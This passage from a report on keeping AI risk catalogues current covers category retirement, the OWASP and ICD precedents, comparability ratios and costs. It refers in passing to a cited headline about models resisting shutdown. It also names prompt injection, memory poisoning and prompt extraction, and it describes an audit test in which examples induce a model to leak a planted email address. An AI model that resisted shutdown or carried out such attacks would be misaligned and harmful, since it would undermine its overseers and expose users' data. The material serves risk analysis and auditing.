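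| None | Replaced by another review, or based on individual patients' data | 54 (10.7%) |

Reviews rarely ended because researchers had answered the question. Even among the 39 labelled as having firm conclusions, at least half still called for more research on the same question. Fourteen of the 39 had a GRADE table, and only three of those both rated their evidence as high quality and recommended no further research.

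The label held up fairly well. Of 180 reviews marked stable in 2013, 159 were still stable in 2019, five had been withdrawn and 16 had returned to normal status. Only five of those 16 had added new studies, and two had changed their conclusions. One reopened because a reader complained that its firm conclusion was unjustified. The number of conclusions that needed changing could be higher than two, because teams that had stopped searching would not have found new studies that contradicted their reviews.

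Editorial habits also affected how many reviews were labelled stable. One of Cochrane's 53 review groups was responsible for 219 of the stable reviews, while 20 groups had none. In 2019 Cochrane replaced the label with "no update planned". The specific reasons it offers for this status do not include having enough evidence.

Bastian and Hemkens warn that following only active research areas would let trial funders decide which reviews stay current. AI risk catalogues face the same problem. A lack of new papers about AI welfare, for example, could mean that few people are paid to study it. Maintainers who stop searching for evidence on a quiet subject should still check it about once a year.

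### Grounds for retiring a category

There are four main grounds for withdrawing a category, and each needs different evidence:

| Ground | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Another category has absorbed it | Coders can move a sample of its entries to the other category without losing a distinction that users need |
| Nobody has ever observed the risk | A long period without cases, a reporting system that would have found them, and a reason to think the harm cannot happen |
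| The technology has gone | Nobody still runs the systems concerned, including old copies |
| The category is badly defined | Coders still disagree about what belongs in it after maintainers have rewritten the definition |

Absorption is the easiest reason for retirement to test, and a mistake does little damage if maintainers keep the old codes. A bad definition is a reason to replace a category, but the risk that the category was meant to describe may be real and still need a place in the catalogue.

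It is hard to show that a technology is out of use, because people can keep using openly available models for years. Maintainers should also check whether a listed harm depended on that technology, since a flaw in one type of chatbot may reappear in the next.

The weakest reason to retire a category is that no case of it has ever been observed. Suppose that cases occur at a steady rate of *λ* a year and none has been recorded in five years. If every case is recorded, the chance of seeing none is *e*^(−5*λ*), which is 5% when *λ* is 0.6. The record is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to 0.6 a year, or about one case every 20 months. If only one case in five is reported, the limit rises to three a year.

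Maintainers should not use this ground alone for severe risks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out how the company prepares for them in its models, accepts that new risks may need significant safeguards against "harms that have never been realized".

### Why a risk may have few incidents

Incident counts can also be low because safeguards are working. Suppose attackers try one method 10,000 times a month and defences stop 99.9% of the attempts, leaving ten incidents. A second method has no defences but also leads to ten incidents a month, because attackers try it only ten times and succeed every time. If maintainers retired the category for the first method and companies then relaxed their defences until they stopped only 99% of attempts, incidents would rise to 100 a month.

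OWASP, a software security nonprofit, ranks the main security risks in software built on large language models in its Top 10 for LLM Applications. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (Lambros and Wilson, 2026) compared experts' ranking of 20 candidate risks with a ranking based on 6,639 incident records. Lambros and Wilson both help lead the OWASP project, but this was not an official OWASP analysis, and they ran it before OWASP published the 2026 list in August.

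The two rankings agreed only weakly. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57. These five risks differed most:

| Risk | Experts' rank | Incident rank (90% interval) | Suggested explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 12 (4 to 18) | Defences stop many attacks |
| Poisoning an agent's long-term memory | 4 | 16 (6 to 20) | Threat is too new |
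| Attacks through MCP, a standard for connecting models to tools | 7 | 16 (6 to 20) | Threat is too new |
| Misinformation | 13 | 2 (1 to 5) | Many deepfake cases, and overlap with other categories |
| Use of language models as weapons | 17 | 8 (3 to 15) | Very broad definition |

If OWASP had kept only the ten risks that ranked highest by incidents, it would have dropped prompt injection, which its experts considered the most important. Lambros and Wilson suggest that defences keep the number of incidents down, but they did not test this explanation. Misfiling may also lower the count, because attackers often expose a system's hidden instructions to write a better injection, and the classifier had trouble telling the two apart. Either way, the low count would have been a poor reason to retire the category.

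Maintainers can check whether safeguards explain a low count by asking companies how many attempts they block and by looking for tests of models without the safeguards. If attacks still work on those models, the risk is dormant. A risk is dead only if its cause is gone and unlikely to return.

The World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, but the tenth revision of its International Classification of Diseases kept a code for the disease, with a note that the code remained for surveillance. If smallpox returned, doctors could record the first case correctly. An AI risk catalogue could similarly mark a category "dormant" and stop frequent searches while keeping its code.

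### How older schemes handle retired entries

Mature classifications rarely delete an entry. Instead, they deprecate it, which means they close it to new use, keep its record and point to any replacement.

MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking techniques, uses two labels for retired entries. It labels an entry "revoked" when another entry replaces it, and links the old entry to the new one. It labels an entry "deprecated" when its maintainers no longer think the entry is worth tracking and have no replacement. ATT&CK used to list attackers' use of PowerShell, a Windows tool for running commands, as technique T1086. When it introduced sub-techniques in 2020, for example, it revoked T1086 and linked it to T1059.001, a sub-technique of a broader entry on running commands and scripts.

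The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a list of software flaws that MITRE also runs, keeps a page for each deprecated entry, so someone who finds the entry's number in an old security report can still learn what it meant. The page for CWE-132, for example, explains that the entry duplicated CWE-170 and that its content has moved there.

The Gene Ontology, a structured vocabulary for describing what genes do, keeps an obsolete term's identifier and never gives it to another term. It can also add one of two kinds of pointer to the obsolete term. "Replaced by" gives an exact substitute, so software can update old records automatically. "Consider" lists one or more terms that might fit, and a person has to choose.

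AI risk catalogues would benefit from distinguishing merged categories from split ones. If two categories merge, software can move every old entry to the new one, but if a category splits, someone may have to read the old entries again. The link from the old category to its replacements should warn users about this. If the old category were deleted instead, users would have to work out the replacement themselves.

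### Persuasion at OpenAI and Google

AI companies have already had to make this kind of decision about the risk that models will manipulate people.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, a test version from December 2023, tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. In April 2025 the company replaced it with a version that tracked a risk only if it was plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" meant thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

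OpenAI dropped persuasion because the category did not meet its criteria, and added that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company would instead rely on rules for how its models behave, limits on using its products in political campaigns, and investigations of misuse.

OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked categories for reasons of scope. It did not cite any evidence that models had become less persuasive or that the risk had fallen. In December 2024 it had rated its o1 model "medium" for persuasion and only "low" for cybersecurity, which it kept as a category. The company also had an interest in shortening the list, since each tracked category means more testing before a release, but its documents do not show whether this influenced the decision.

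The new framework also had a halfway category for risks that needed more research. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological threats there because fully studying nuclear weapons development requires access to classified information. OpenAI did not include persuasion even in this category, and the blogger thezvi objected to this in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. Fortune (2025) quotes Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe, who was more neutral and thought OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a wider social and regulatory issue.

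Google did the opposite five months later, in September, when its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) added a category for "harmful manipulation". Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reports that the category covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations.

The evidence about persuasion is unlikely to have reversed in five months. Google's category covers misuse that could reasonably cause "large scale harm", a looser test than OpenAI's figures for deaths and damage. Google was also still working out how to measure the risk. The following March, Google DeepMind (2026) called the category "exploratory" and described an experiment that randomly assigned people to an AI system with explicit instructions to steer them, an AI system without such instructions, or no AI. Google's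 *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, kept the category.

Manipulation has since returned to OpenAI's published risk categories, though not to its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with laws in California and the European Union, covers "harmful manipulation" alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI names the same four risks. OpenAI's framework still treats manipulation differently from the other three. It sets no risk levels for manipulation and recommends monitoring models after release over testing them beforehand.

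It also uses a much lower threshold for severe harm, which includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. A company can therefore list a risk in one document and omit it from another without changing its view of the evidence. A catalogue that compares company frameworks should record each threshold next to the category, or readers may mistake a difference in scope for a disagreement about danger.

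### Entries that left the OWASP list

OWASP published its first list for language model applications in 2023. Six of the ten entries continued in the 2025 edition, three of them under slightly different names. The other four no longer had an entry of their own:

| 2023 entry | Closest match in the 2025 edition |
|---|---|
| Model denial of service | Unbounded consumption, which also covers runaway costs |
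| Model theft | Partly covered by unbounded consumption |
| Overreliance | Discussed under misinformation |
| Insecure plugin design | No single successor; excessive agency covers plugins with too much power |

The first three were mostly changes of scope, because broader entries absorbed all or part of the old ones. The more instructive case is insecure plugin design. Plugins were an early way to connect language models to other software. They soon became less important, but models kept using outside tools. By 2026 experts ranked attacks through MCP, a newer way to connect those tools, seventh among the 20 candidate risks. Plugins and MCP tools have different flaws, but both can let an attacker misuse a model's connection to other software. A broader category for insecure connections to tools could have covered both.

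The OWASP list is limited to ten entries, so a risk can be dropped because others now rank higher. Anyone who uses the list as a catalogue could easily think the risk had been retired. A separate page of former entries would prevent this confusion.

The 2026 edition kept all ten subjects from 2025 but renamed "system prompt leakage" as "hidden context exposure". The project folded four narrower risks into existing entries and left six new candidates off the list, including MCP attacks. When Lambros and Wilson counted incidents for the combined ranking, they included incidents from the four narrower risks in the totals for the broader entries. This is good practice, because otherwise a merger would make a risk seem to have become rarer.

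Evidence had a limited role in the 2026 ranking. Experts' votes counted for three quarters of each score and incident data for one quarter, and only about 29 people voted. Three entries were scored on votes alone because the incident data could not measure them reliably. One was "vector and embedding weaknesses", which covers attacks on the numerical representations that AI systems use to search documents. Only 13% of the incidents the classifier put in this category belonged there.

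That result is a reason to examine the definition, especially since Lambros and Wilson found higher precision for categories with clearer boundaries. It does not show that the risk is unimportant. The classifier often confused the entry with data poisoning, so merging the two might make coding more reliable, but they could need different defences. OWASP should test the merger on old cases before deciding.

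### The plan to edit NIST's framework

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which many organisations use to structure their policies. In July 2025 the White House told NIST, in *America's AI Action Plan*, to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework.

The plan justified this by citing free speech and the need for AI systems to be objective. It did not argue that AI-generated misinformation had become rare or that another category already covered it. Politics therefore drove this change much more clearly than it did the changes at OpenAI, Google or OWASP.

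A catalogue can list misinformation as a risk without recommending that anyone censor it. The government does have a reasonable argument for its position. People disagree about what counts as misinformation, a government that asks companies to reduce it may put pressure on lawful speech, and elected governments are entitled to change their agencies' priorities. But this argument concerns who should act against misinformation and how. If the definition is the problem, NIST could replace it with a narrower one, such as fraud or the impersonation of election officials.

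In the OWASP comparison, the incident data ranked misinformation second of the 20 risks. That ranking is uncertain, because many of the cases came from a database of AI harms on which Lambros and Wilson had not measured the classifier's precision, and because a political deepfake could fit three of the categories. Even so, misinformation appeared too often in the data to justify removing it for lack of incidents.

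Other catalogues do not have to copy a change like this. Maintainers who take their categories from a government framework should check why an entry was removed before removing their own. If the reason was political, they can keep the category and note that the official framework no longer includes it.

### A retirement rule

Before maintainers retire a category, they should do four things:

1. State the ground for retirement and publish the evidence for it. If the reason is a change of scope or a government instruction, they should admit this.
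2. Give at least six months' notice and ask users for objections. During this time the category stays open.
3. Name a successor and explain whether software can move old entries automatically or a person has to recode them. If there is no successor, they should explain where new cases will go.
4. Set a condition for reopening the category, and search for cases that meet it at least once a year.

The six-month period is a judgement, and a shorter one could be enough for a catalogue with few users. Maintainers can close a category to new entries immediately if its definition is causing serious errors, but they should still keep the old record and never reuse its number.

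OpenAI's removal of persuasion would have passed only part of this test. The company gave a reason and named the policies that would cover persuasion instead. But it announced the change on the day it published the new framework, and set no specific condition for bringing the category back. It promised only to review its categories periodically or when it learned "significant new information".

A better condition for reopening a dormant category would name something maintainers can observe. For a severe risk, one credible case or one successful test on a current model should be enough. For a less serious risk, maintainers could wait for five independent cases within a year, the same number that would justify a new category. They should also reopen a category if companies remove the safeguards that had been preventing cases.

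An invented notice for retiring a plugin category might read: "The category 'Insecure plugin design' will close to new entries on 1 July 2027. Our coders found that 46 of its 50 entries fit under 'Insecure tool connections', which will replace it. The other four need individual review. We will search for plugin incidents every June and reopen the category if we find five in a year that do not fit the replacement."

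## Comparing records across versions of a catalogue

When the rules for a category change, its yearly count can jump even if nothing has changed in the world, so anyone tracking AI incidents over time needs to know how much of a jump comes from the new rules. Health statisticians have long experience with this problem, because the United States adopted ten revisions of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD) between 1900 and 1999.

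### From ICD-9 to ICD-10

The tenth revision, ICD-10, took effect for American deaths in 1999. It had about 8,000 categories, compared with about 5,000 in ICD-9, and it changed some of the rules for choosing the underlying cause of a death. A death certificate can list several conditions, but the main statistics count only the underlying cause, which is the one that started the chain of events leading to death. Pneumonia often follows another illness, and under ICD-10 coders attribute it to a much wider range of illnesses. A death with both stroke and pneumonia on the certificate is therefore more likely to be counted as a stroke death than it was under ICD-9.

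Recorded deaths from influenza and pneumonia fell 30.7%, from 91,871 in 1998 to 63,686 in 1999. To measure the effect of switching from ICD-9 to ICD-10, Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001), in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*, classified the same records under both sets of rules, a method called bridge coding. They took deaths from 1996, which already had ICD-9 codes, and added ICD-10 codes, mostly with software. Their preliminary sample contained 1,852,671 of that year's 2,314,690 deaths (80%). Most of the others were missing because the software could not code them and staff had not yet coded them by hand.

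For each cause, they divided the number of deaths under ICD-10 by the number under ICD-9 to get a comparability ratio:

| Cause | Ratio | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Influenza and pneumonia | 0.6982 | Coders more often attribute pneumonia to another condition |
| Alzheimer's disease | 1.5536 | It now includes "Alzheimer's-type dementia", which used to count as presenile dementia |
| Septicemia | 1.1949 | Coders now choose it over pneumonia when a certificate lists both |
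| Cancer | 1.0068 | Gains and losses almost cancel out |

Multiplying the 1998 count for influenza and pneumonia by 0.6982 gives 64,144 deaths in ICD-10 terms. From that figure, deaths fell only 0.7%, to 63,686, so the new rules produced almost all of the apparent improvement. The final ratios were similar. CDC's *Comparability ratio*, a page from the US public health agency, gives 0.6974 for influenza and pneumonia and 1.5812 for Alzheimer's disease.

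A ratio can be close to 1 even if the category contains different deaths under the two versions. *The impact on relative risk estimates of inconsistencies between ICD-9 and ICD-10* compared the two codes for each of 2,296,922 deaths and found that agreement ranged from 26% to 100%, depending on the category. Poor agreement can distort comparisons between groups if one group's records mostly have old codes and the other's mostly have new ones. For example, if incidents with older AI chatbots have old codes and incidents with AI agents have new ones, a difference between the two groups could come entirely from the change in coding rules.

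### A worked example for AI incidents

Suppose maintainers change their definition of privacy incidents so that cases in which an AI agent reads files without permission now count as security incidents instead. They code 200 past incidents under both definitions and count 50 privacy incidents under the old one and 40 under the new one. The comparability ratio is 40/50, or 0.8.

If a catalogue's new rules count only 80% of the privacy incidents that the old rules would have counted, a change in the yearly count from 100 under the old rules to 88 under the new ones looks like a fall of 12%. Under the old rules, the second count would have been 88/0.8, or 110, so privacy incidents rose by 10%.

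The ratio is only an estimate, because it comes from a sample. Let *a* be the number of incidents that count as privacy under both sets of rules, *b* the number that count only under the old rules, *c* the number that count only under the new rules, and *R* the ratio. The standard error is approximately:

√(*a*(1 − *R*)² + *bR*² + *c*) / (*a* + *b*)

If 10 incidents left the category and none joined it, the standard error is 0.057 and the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.69 to 0.91. The 88 incidents could correspond to between 97 and 128 in old terms, so the maintainers could not be sure that there had been a rise. If 20 incidents left and 10 joined, the ratio is still 0.8, but the interval widens to 0.61 to 0.99. Chance variation in the yearly counts adds uncertainty.

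Health statistics have the same problem with rare causes of death. *Cause-of-Death Categories and Comparability Ratios for Selected 113 Causes of Death*, from the Arizona Department of Health Services, lists 37 deaths from salmonella under ICD-9 and 30 under ICD-10, a ratio of 0.81 with an interval from 0.68 to 0.94. Many categories in an AI incident database would be this small or smaller, so maintainers may need to double-code every incident in a rare category instead of a sample.

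The sample should also include difficult cases. Anderson and colleagues published no ratio for a cause if their file contained fewer than half of the deaths from that cause, because the records that software rejects may differ from the rest. Maintainers who double-code only clear-cut incidents will probably underestimate the effect of the new rules.

### Why a ratio expires

A comparability ratio depends on the mix of cases in the year used to calculate it. Nearly all the deaths that ICD-10 added to Alzheimer's disease had been classified as presenile dementia under ICD-9. Deaths in that category rose from 11,877 in 1996 to 15,672 in 1998, while deaths under Alzheimer's disease grew much more slowly. Anderson and colleagues therefore estimated that the ratio, 1.55 for deaths in 1996, would have been at least 1.69 for 1998 and might have reached 1.8 or 1.9 for 1999.

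In the AI example, agents that read files without permission made up 20% of privacy incidents under the old rules. If that share had risen to 40% by the following year, the correct ratio would be 0.6, and the 88 incidents would correspond to about 147 under the old rules, not 110. The mix of AI incidents can change much faster than the mix of causes of death. Maintainers should therefore code incidents from the year of the change under both sets of rules, and repeat this each year for as long as people compare new figures with the old series.

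A ratio for all incidents may also be wrong for some types of incident. CDC warns against applying its ratios to particular age groups, races or sexes, because causes of death differ between these groups. Countries can differ too, and Statistics Canada's *Comparability of ICD-10 and ICD-9 for Mortality Statistics in Canada* describes a separate study of Canadian deaths from 1999. A company that keeps its own incident log should likewise calculate its own ratios.

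A broader category sometimes makes bridge coding unnecessary. Privacy and security form a single domain in the MIT AI Risk Repository, so moving incidents from one to the other would leave the domain's total unchanged. Someone who needs only a rough long-term trend could use that total, though it gives less detail than separate counts.

Ratios cannot correct for a change in which incidents a database collects. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) used to cover all machine-learning systems but now covers only general-purpose AI. AVID kept its older records as "legacy entries", with a note that those from before 2025 were chosen under the broader scope. Users who read the note can at least see that a difference between the two periods may come from the change in scope.

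### Identifiers, version numbers and frozen releases

Maintainers can prevent some breaks by giving each category a permanent identifier, such as "R0412", that does not depend on its name and so does not need to change when the name's spelling is corrected. The Data Privacy Vocabulary (DPV), a list of privacy and AI terms that software can read, includes each term's name in its identifier. When the W3C community group that maintains DPV corrected spelling mistakes in some identifiers, existing uses of them broke, according to the group's *Changelog for DPV 2.2*.

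Keeping an identifier while changing its meaning causes a less visible problem. W3C DPVCG's *Changelog for DPV 2.3* (2026) reports that the term "ServiceProvision" now has a narrower meaning, and that a new term, "ServiceManagement", covers the wider group. A search for "ServiceProvision" still works, but it may return older records that don't fit the narrower meaning. Giving that meaning a new identifier would have been safer.

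Version numbers can signal such changes to users. In semantic versioning, a convention from software, the first number goes up when a change breaks existing uses, and the second goes up when an addition leaves them working. Dublin Core, a metadata standards organisation, lists DPV as following this convention. But the DPV group called the change to "ServiceProvision" breaking, and the version went only from 2.2 to 2.3. The group expected little trouble for existing users, but anyone who looked only at the version number would have missed the change.

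An AI risk catalogue could raise the first number for a category change and the second for a content update. The Repository's domain releases would then look like this:

| Current name | Change to the domains | Proposed number |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | First release | 1.0 |
| Version 2 | More entries, same 23 subdomains | 1.1 |
| Version 3 | New multi-agent subdomain | 2.0 |
| Version 4 | More entries, same 24 subdomains | 2.1 |

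The Causal Taxonomy would need its own number, because its definition of "Other" under Entity changed while the domains stayed the same.

Users also need access to old versions. DPV 2.0 introduced a permanent web address for each release and another address that always leads to the latest one (W3C DPVCG, *Changelog for DPV 2.0*, 2024). A researcher can cite the permanent address so that readers see the definitions used in the research, while a developer who wants current terms can use the address for the latest release. Each numbered release must stay unchanged, and any corrections must go into a new one.

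### Crosswalks and original descriptions

A crosswalk maps the categories of one version to those of another. ICD-10 shows why merged categories are easier to convert than split ones. It merged ICD-9's three codes for essential hypertension into one, so software can convert those old records automatically. It also replaced ICD-9's single code for heart attacks with six, most of which specify where in the heart the damage occurred. The old code does not record the location, so somebody has to go back to the death certificate. Converting from ICD-10 to ICD-9 is easy for heart attacks but not for hypertension.

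When a category splits, bridge coding can help estimate totals for the new categories. If 70% of an old category's incidents belong in new category A and 30% in B, 100 old incidents should contribute about 70 to A and 30 to B. But a crosswalk that sends every record to its most likely replacement would put all 100 in A. Maintainers should therefore publish the shares with the crosswalk, although users still will not know which individual records belong in B.

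Maintainers need the original descriptions to settle individual cases. The final American bridge-coding file contains 2,318,212 death records, but 21,290 of them have no ICD-10 code. According to Miniño and Anderson's *Documentation for the Public Use Multiple Cause of Death File on Comparability*, staff had lost some of the original input files, and others lacked corrections that states had made to the cause of death after an investigation.

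An incident database should therefore store a copy of the source text, where copyright and privacy allow, along with any later corrections, because a linked article may change or disappear. The Repository already keeps the original wording of each risk.

### Recoding with language models

Maintainers who have the original text could avoid ratios by recoding the whole archive under the new rules. Language models have made this very cheap. Rowe and colleagues spent about $3,500 on computing to analyse 5.7 million Reddit posts. At the same price per item, recoding the roughly 1,600 reports in the AI Incident Database would cost about a dollar. Even if longer texts and a better model made each report a thousand times more expensive to recode, the total would be about $1,000. Most of the cost would come from checking the results.

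Errors matter even if the model makes them at a steady rate. Suppose that a database receives 1,000 incidents a year, and that a model finds 90% of the privacy incidents but also wrongly labels some of the others:

| Year | True privacy incidents | Share of other incidents wrongly labelled | Model's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100 | 5% | 135 |
| Second year, same model | 200 | 5% | 220 |
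| Second year, new model | 100 | 2% | 108 |

With the same model in both years, the count rises by only 63% when the true number doubles. With a more accurate model in the second year, the count falls by 20% even though the true number stays the same, just as it would after a category change with a ratio of 0.8.

Maintainers can correct the counts if they know the error rates. With *N* incidents in total, a share *s* of privacy incidents that the model finds, and a share *f* of other incidents that it wrongly labels, the true number is:

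(model's count − *fN*) / (*s* − *f*)

For the first year, this gives (135 − 50)/0.85, or 100. To estimate *s* and *f*, people have to code a random sample themselves. The sample should include incidents from several years, because a model may make different mistakes with older reports that use different terms.

There is little direct evidence about language models recoding archives between versions, but software errors affected the American study. Mistakes in the software's coding tables caused part of the apparent fall in deaths from viral hepatitis and tuberculosis, and most of a 9% fall in bacterial sepsis among newborns. The statisticians planned to correct these errors in later data, but this would make the counts jump unless they also corrected the earlier years.

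Language models make recoding affordable enough to be the normal response to a category change, but maintainers still have to manage the process. They should run one model with one set of instructions over the whole archive and keep the old codes. If they later switch models, they should recode everything or code a sample with both models. The instructions should also include a "not stated" option. A news report from 2019 may not mention whether several AI systems interacted, and without that option the model will assign a code that the report doesn't support.

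### One taxonomy or several?

Some organisations build their data around a single main taxonomy. The MIT AI Risk Initiative links its risks, incidents, governance documents and mitigations through a shared structure, so a user can look up a risk and find both the harm it has caused and the rules that address it. But changing one category can affect every linked dataset.

The AI Incident Database hosts several taxonomies because its founders assumed that reasonable people could classify the same incident differently. One covers types of harm, another covers an AI system's goals, its methods and the technical cause of its failure, and others come from MIT. Sidhu and colleagues think this variety can be useful because the taxonomies help answer different questions. AVID used to sort every record by its own scheme of security, ethics and performance, but its new Taxonomy Library treats that scheme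 as one of several. Organisations can add their own frameworks in a standard format and apply them to the same records.

Using several taxonomies makes a catalogue easier to change, because maintainers can add a new taxonomy without altering the old codes. They can also keep coding incidents under both the old and new versions, which amounts to continuous bridge coding. But each additional taxonomy requires more coding. Sidhu and colleagues report that nobody has applied any of the AI Incident Database's taxonomies to the full database. A trend based on any one of them could therefore reflect which incidents volunteers had coded.

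The best approach is probably for coders to apply one core taxonomy to every record and treat others as optional. Users can then calculate trends from the core taxonomy, while specialists can use categories that suit their work. Language models could help fill in missing codes for the optional taxonomies, provided users can tell machine-assigned codes from human ones.

### Machine-readable vocabularies

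Another approach is to describe each case in separate fields instead of only giving it a category. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) presents two vocabularies for this. The AI Risk Ontology (AIRO) defines general concepts such as an AI system's purpose, the people it affects, the source of a risk and its impact. The Vocabulary of AI Risks (VAIR) adds more specific terms under those concepts.

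One example is an Uber system that used facial recognition to check drivers' identities. It repeatedly failed to recognise some drivers, particularly from ethnic minorities, who then lost their work. A record of this case can list the purpose, the technology, the affected people and the harm in separate fields. If a catalogue later added a category for AI systems that wrongly end people's employment, software could search those fields for likely cases without anyone rereading the archive. This works only if the original coder filled in the fields that the new category needs.

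Golpayegani and colleagues began with a single vocabulary and revised it through seven drafts of the EU's AI Act between 2021 and 2024. The general concepts hardly changed, but new specific terms kept appearing, so the team split the vocabulary in two. When lawmakers removed some uses of AI from the list of high-risk applications, the team kept the corresponding terms in VAIR, so old descriptions that used them still make sense.

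Version control for the two vocabularies was weaker. Both have permanent addresses, but the team did not publish successive versions because it wanted the first stable release to match the final law. It recorded changes only in the project's development history, where ordinary users are unlikely to look.

Golpayegani and colleagues found that 22 of 63 studies citing AIRO reused it, as did eight of 58 citing VAIR. The team also added both vocabularies to DPV, which could bring them to more users, but found only two studies that had reused AIRO through DPV. VAIR can't replace a risk catalogue. It has 118 terms for the purposes of AI systems but only five for their impacts, so maintainers would have to add many impact terms of their own.

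### The comparability dilemma

Sidhu and colleagues ask how categories can stay meaningful as technology changes without constant revisions that make records impossible to compare. They give the example of a taxonomy of AI methods from before the transformer, the design behind today's language models. That taxonomy would now put most incidents under "other", so keeping it would make the figures consistent over time but almost useless.

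With bridge coding and stored text, a maintainer who can double-code a few hundred incidents has little reason to keep a bad category just to protect a trend. These tools do not help maintainers choose good categories. Experience with AIRO suggests keeping the main categories general and putting details that change quickly, such as the type of model, in separate fields. But the evidence is limited, because one team tested that design against drafts of one law, not against many years of technological change.

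Frequent revisions would also make comparisons over time less precise, because each revision adds error. In the privacy example, the ratio of 0.8 has a standard error of about 7% of its value. Linking figures across four such changes requires multiplying four ratios, and if their errors are independent, the combined standard error is about 14%. The 95% margin is then roughly 28% either way, enough to hide most moderate trends. Maintainers who have kept the original text can avoid this build-up of error by coding one sample directly under both the oldest and the newest rules.

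## What category changes cost the bodies that rely on catalogues

When maintainers change a category, other organisations may have to update the controls, tests and forms they built on it, and people who had no part in the decision do most of this work.

### Who depends on the categories

The MIT AI Risk Initiative and CSET map more than 1,000 governance documents to risk categories. If a category splits, someone has to decide which half each law or standard addresses.

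Companies build products on the categories too. Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, used the Repository as a starting point for a framework that connects over 100 regulations, 80 risk scenarios and 100 controls. In a testimonial on the MIT AI Risk Initiative's website, Credo AI's head of AI says the Repository covers over 1,600 risks from 65 frameworks, which matches version 3. The testimonial may be old, but customers can't easily tell which version the controls reflect.

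Incident laws use their own categories, which can affect how quickly a company must act. Sidhu and colleagues explain that the EU's AI Act gives a company two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. Moving a type of incident from one category to another would therefore change its legal deadline. New York has adopted California's definition of a "critical safety incident", so developers can use one definition in both states until either state changes it.

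Sidhu and colleagues argue that conflicting legal definitions cause more trouble than competing taxonomies. A database can apply several taxonomies to the same incident, but a company has to know whether the law requires a report.

Maintainers cannot easily warn everyone affected by a category change. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports over 370,000 website users but only about 5,000 newsletter followers. The organisations that rely on the Repository most are probably more likely to subscribe, but nobody keeps a list of them.

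### One change, link by link

Eticas, an AI auditing company, has changed a category that it also uses in tests. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) follows one risk, the leaking of personal data, from the frameworks that cover it to a grade for a particular model.

Eticas matches the risk to seven outside frameworks, including the Repository, the AI Act and guidance from NIST. Four matches are exact, two are close and one is narrow. The test for this risk puts an email address into a model's context and measures how often the model later reveals it. In published results for a 2023 version of GPT-4, the model never revealed the address when it had seen no example of a leak. It did so in 51% of trials after one example and 84% after three. Eticas converts these rates into severity scores of 1, 4 and 5 out of 5. The worst score sets the grade, which is E,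 the lowest.

Version 3 of the taxonomy broadened the category from personal data to sensitive information. Eticas redirects the old identifier to the new category and records that the test used version 2. The redirect keeps old links working, but anyone who follows one from an old audit will find a wider definition than the one the auditors tested. The grade is still valid for personal data, but it does not cover other sensitive information. Someone also has to recheck the four frameworks listed as exact matches, because a framework that covers only personal data no longer matches exactly.

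Moving a result to another category can even change its score without any new test. Eticas gives the top severity score when a model reveals data from its context in at least 60% of trials. For data the model memorised in training, the threshold is 30%, because the user doesn't know that the data might appear. If Eticas reclassified the 51% result from a context leak to a leak of memorised data, its severity would rise from 4 to 5.

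The table below shows what would happen if the Repository split its privacy subdomain into leaks by models and unauthorised access by AI agents.

| Who is affected | Work needed |
|---|---|
| The Repository's maintainers | Reread the privacy entries, recode them and publish a crosswalk |
| Researchers who map laws and standards | Decide which half each privacy document covers |
| Suppliers of control frameworks | Link each control to one or both halves and tell customers |
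| Auditors | Design tests and severity thresholds for unauthorised access |
| Companies that use AI | Change risk registers and incident forms, and retrain staff |
| Lawyers | Check whether any contract, policy or reporting duty refers to the old category |

Suppose the maintainers spend 40 hours splitting a category, the researchers who map documents spend 50, and 300 companies spend 15 hours each. The total is 4,590 hours, 98% of it spent by the companies. Language models could do much of the recoding cheaply, but companies would still need people to check legal duties and train staff.

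### What new codes cost American medicine

Nobody appears to have measured these costs for an AI risk catalogue. The best comparison is the United States' switch to ICD-10 in medical records and bills in October 2015, 16 years after it began using ICD-10 to classify deaths. The number of diagnosis codes rose from about 14,000 to almost 70,000.

| Source | What it covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2004 | Forecast for the whole health system | $425 million to $1.15 billion once, plus $5 million to $40 million a year |
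| Nachimson Advisors, 2014 | Forecast for one small medical practice | $56,639 to $226,105 |
| PAHCOM, an association of medical office managers, 2015 | Survey of spending by practices with up to six clinicians | $8,167 on average |

The lowest forecast for a small practice was about seven times the average in the survey, partly because the forecast included lost working time and delayed payments after the switch, while the survey took place before it. The consultants were also working for the American Medical Association, which opposed the switch. Maintainers should therefore be cautious when users or their trade associations predict the cost of a category change, and should ask a sample of users afterwards what they spent.

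In *The Costs and Benefits of Moving to the ICD-10 Code Sets*, Libicki and Brahmakulam of RAND also forecast benefits of $700 million to $7.7 billion. A costly change can be worthwhile if the new categories are more useful.

Delays added to the cost. The government first scheduled the switch to the new codes for October 2013, then moved it to 2014, and Congress delayed it again to 2015. Organisations that had prepared on time had to keep their staff trained and their new systems ready while still using the old codes.

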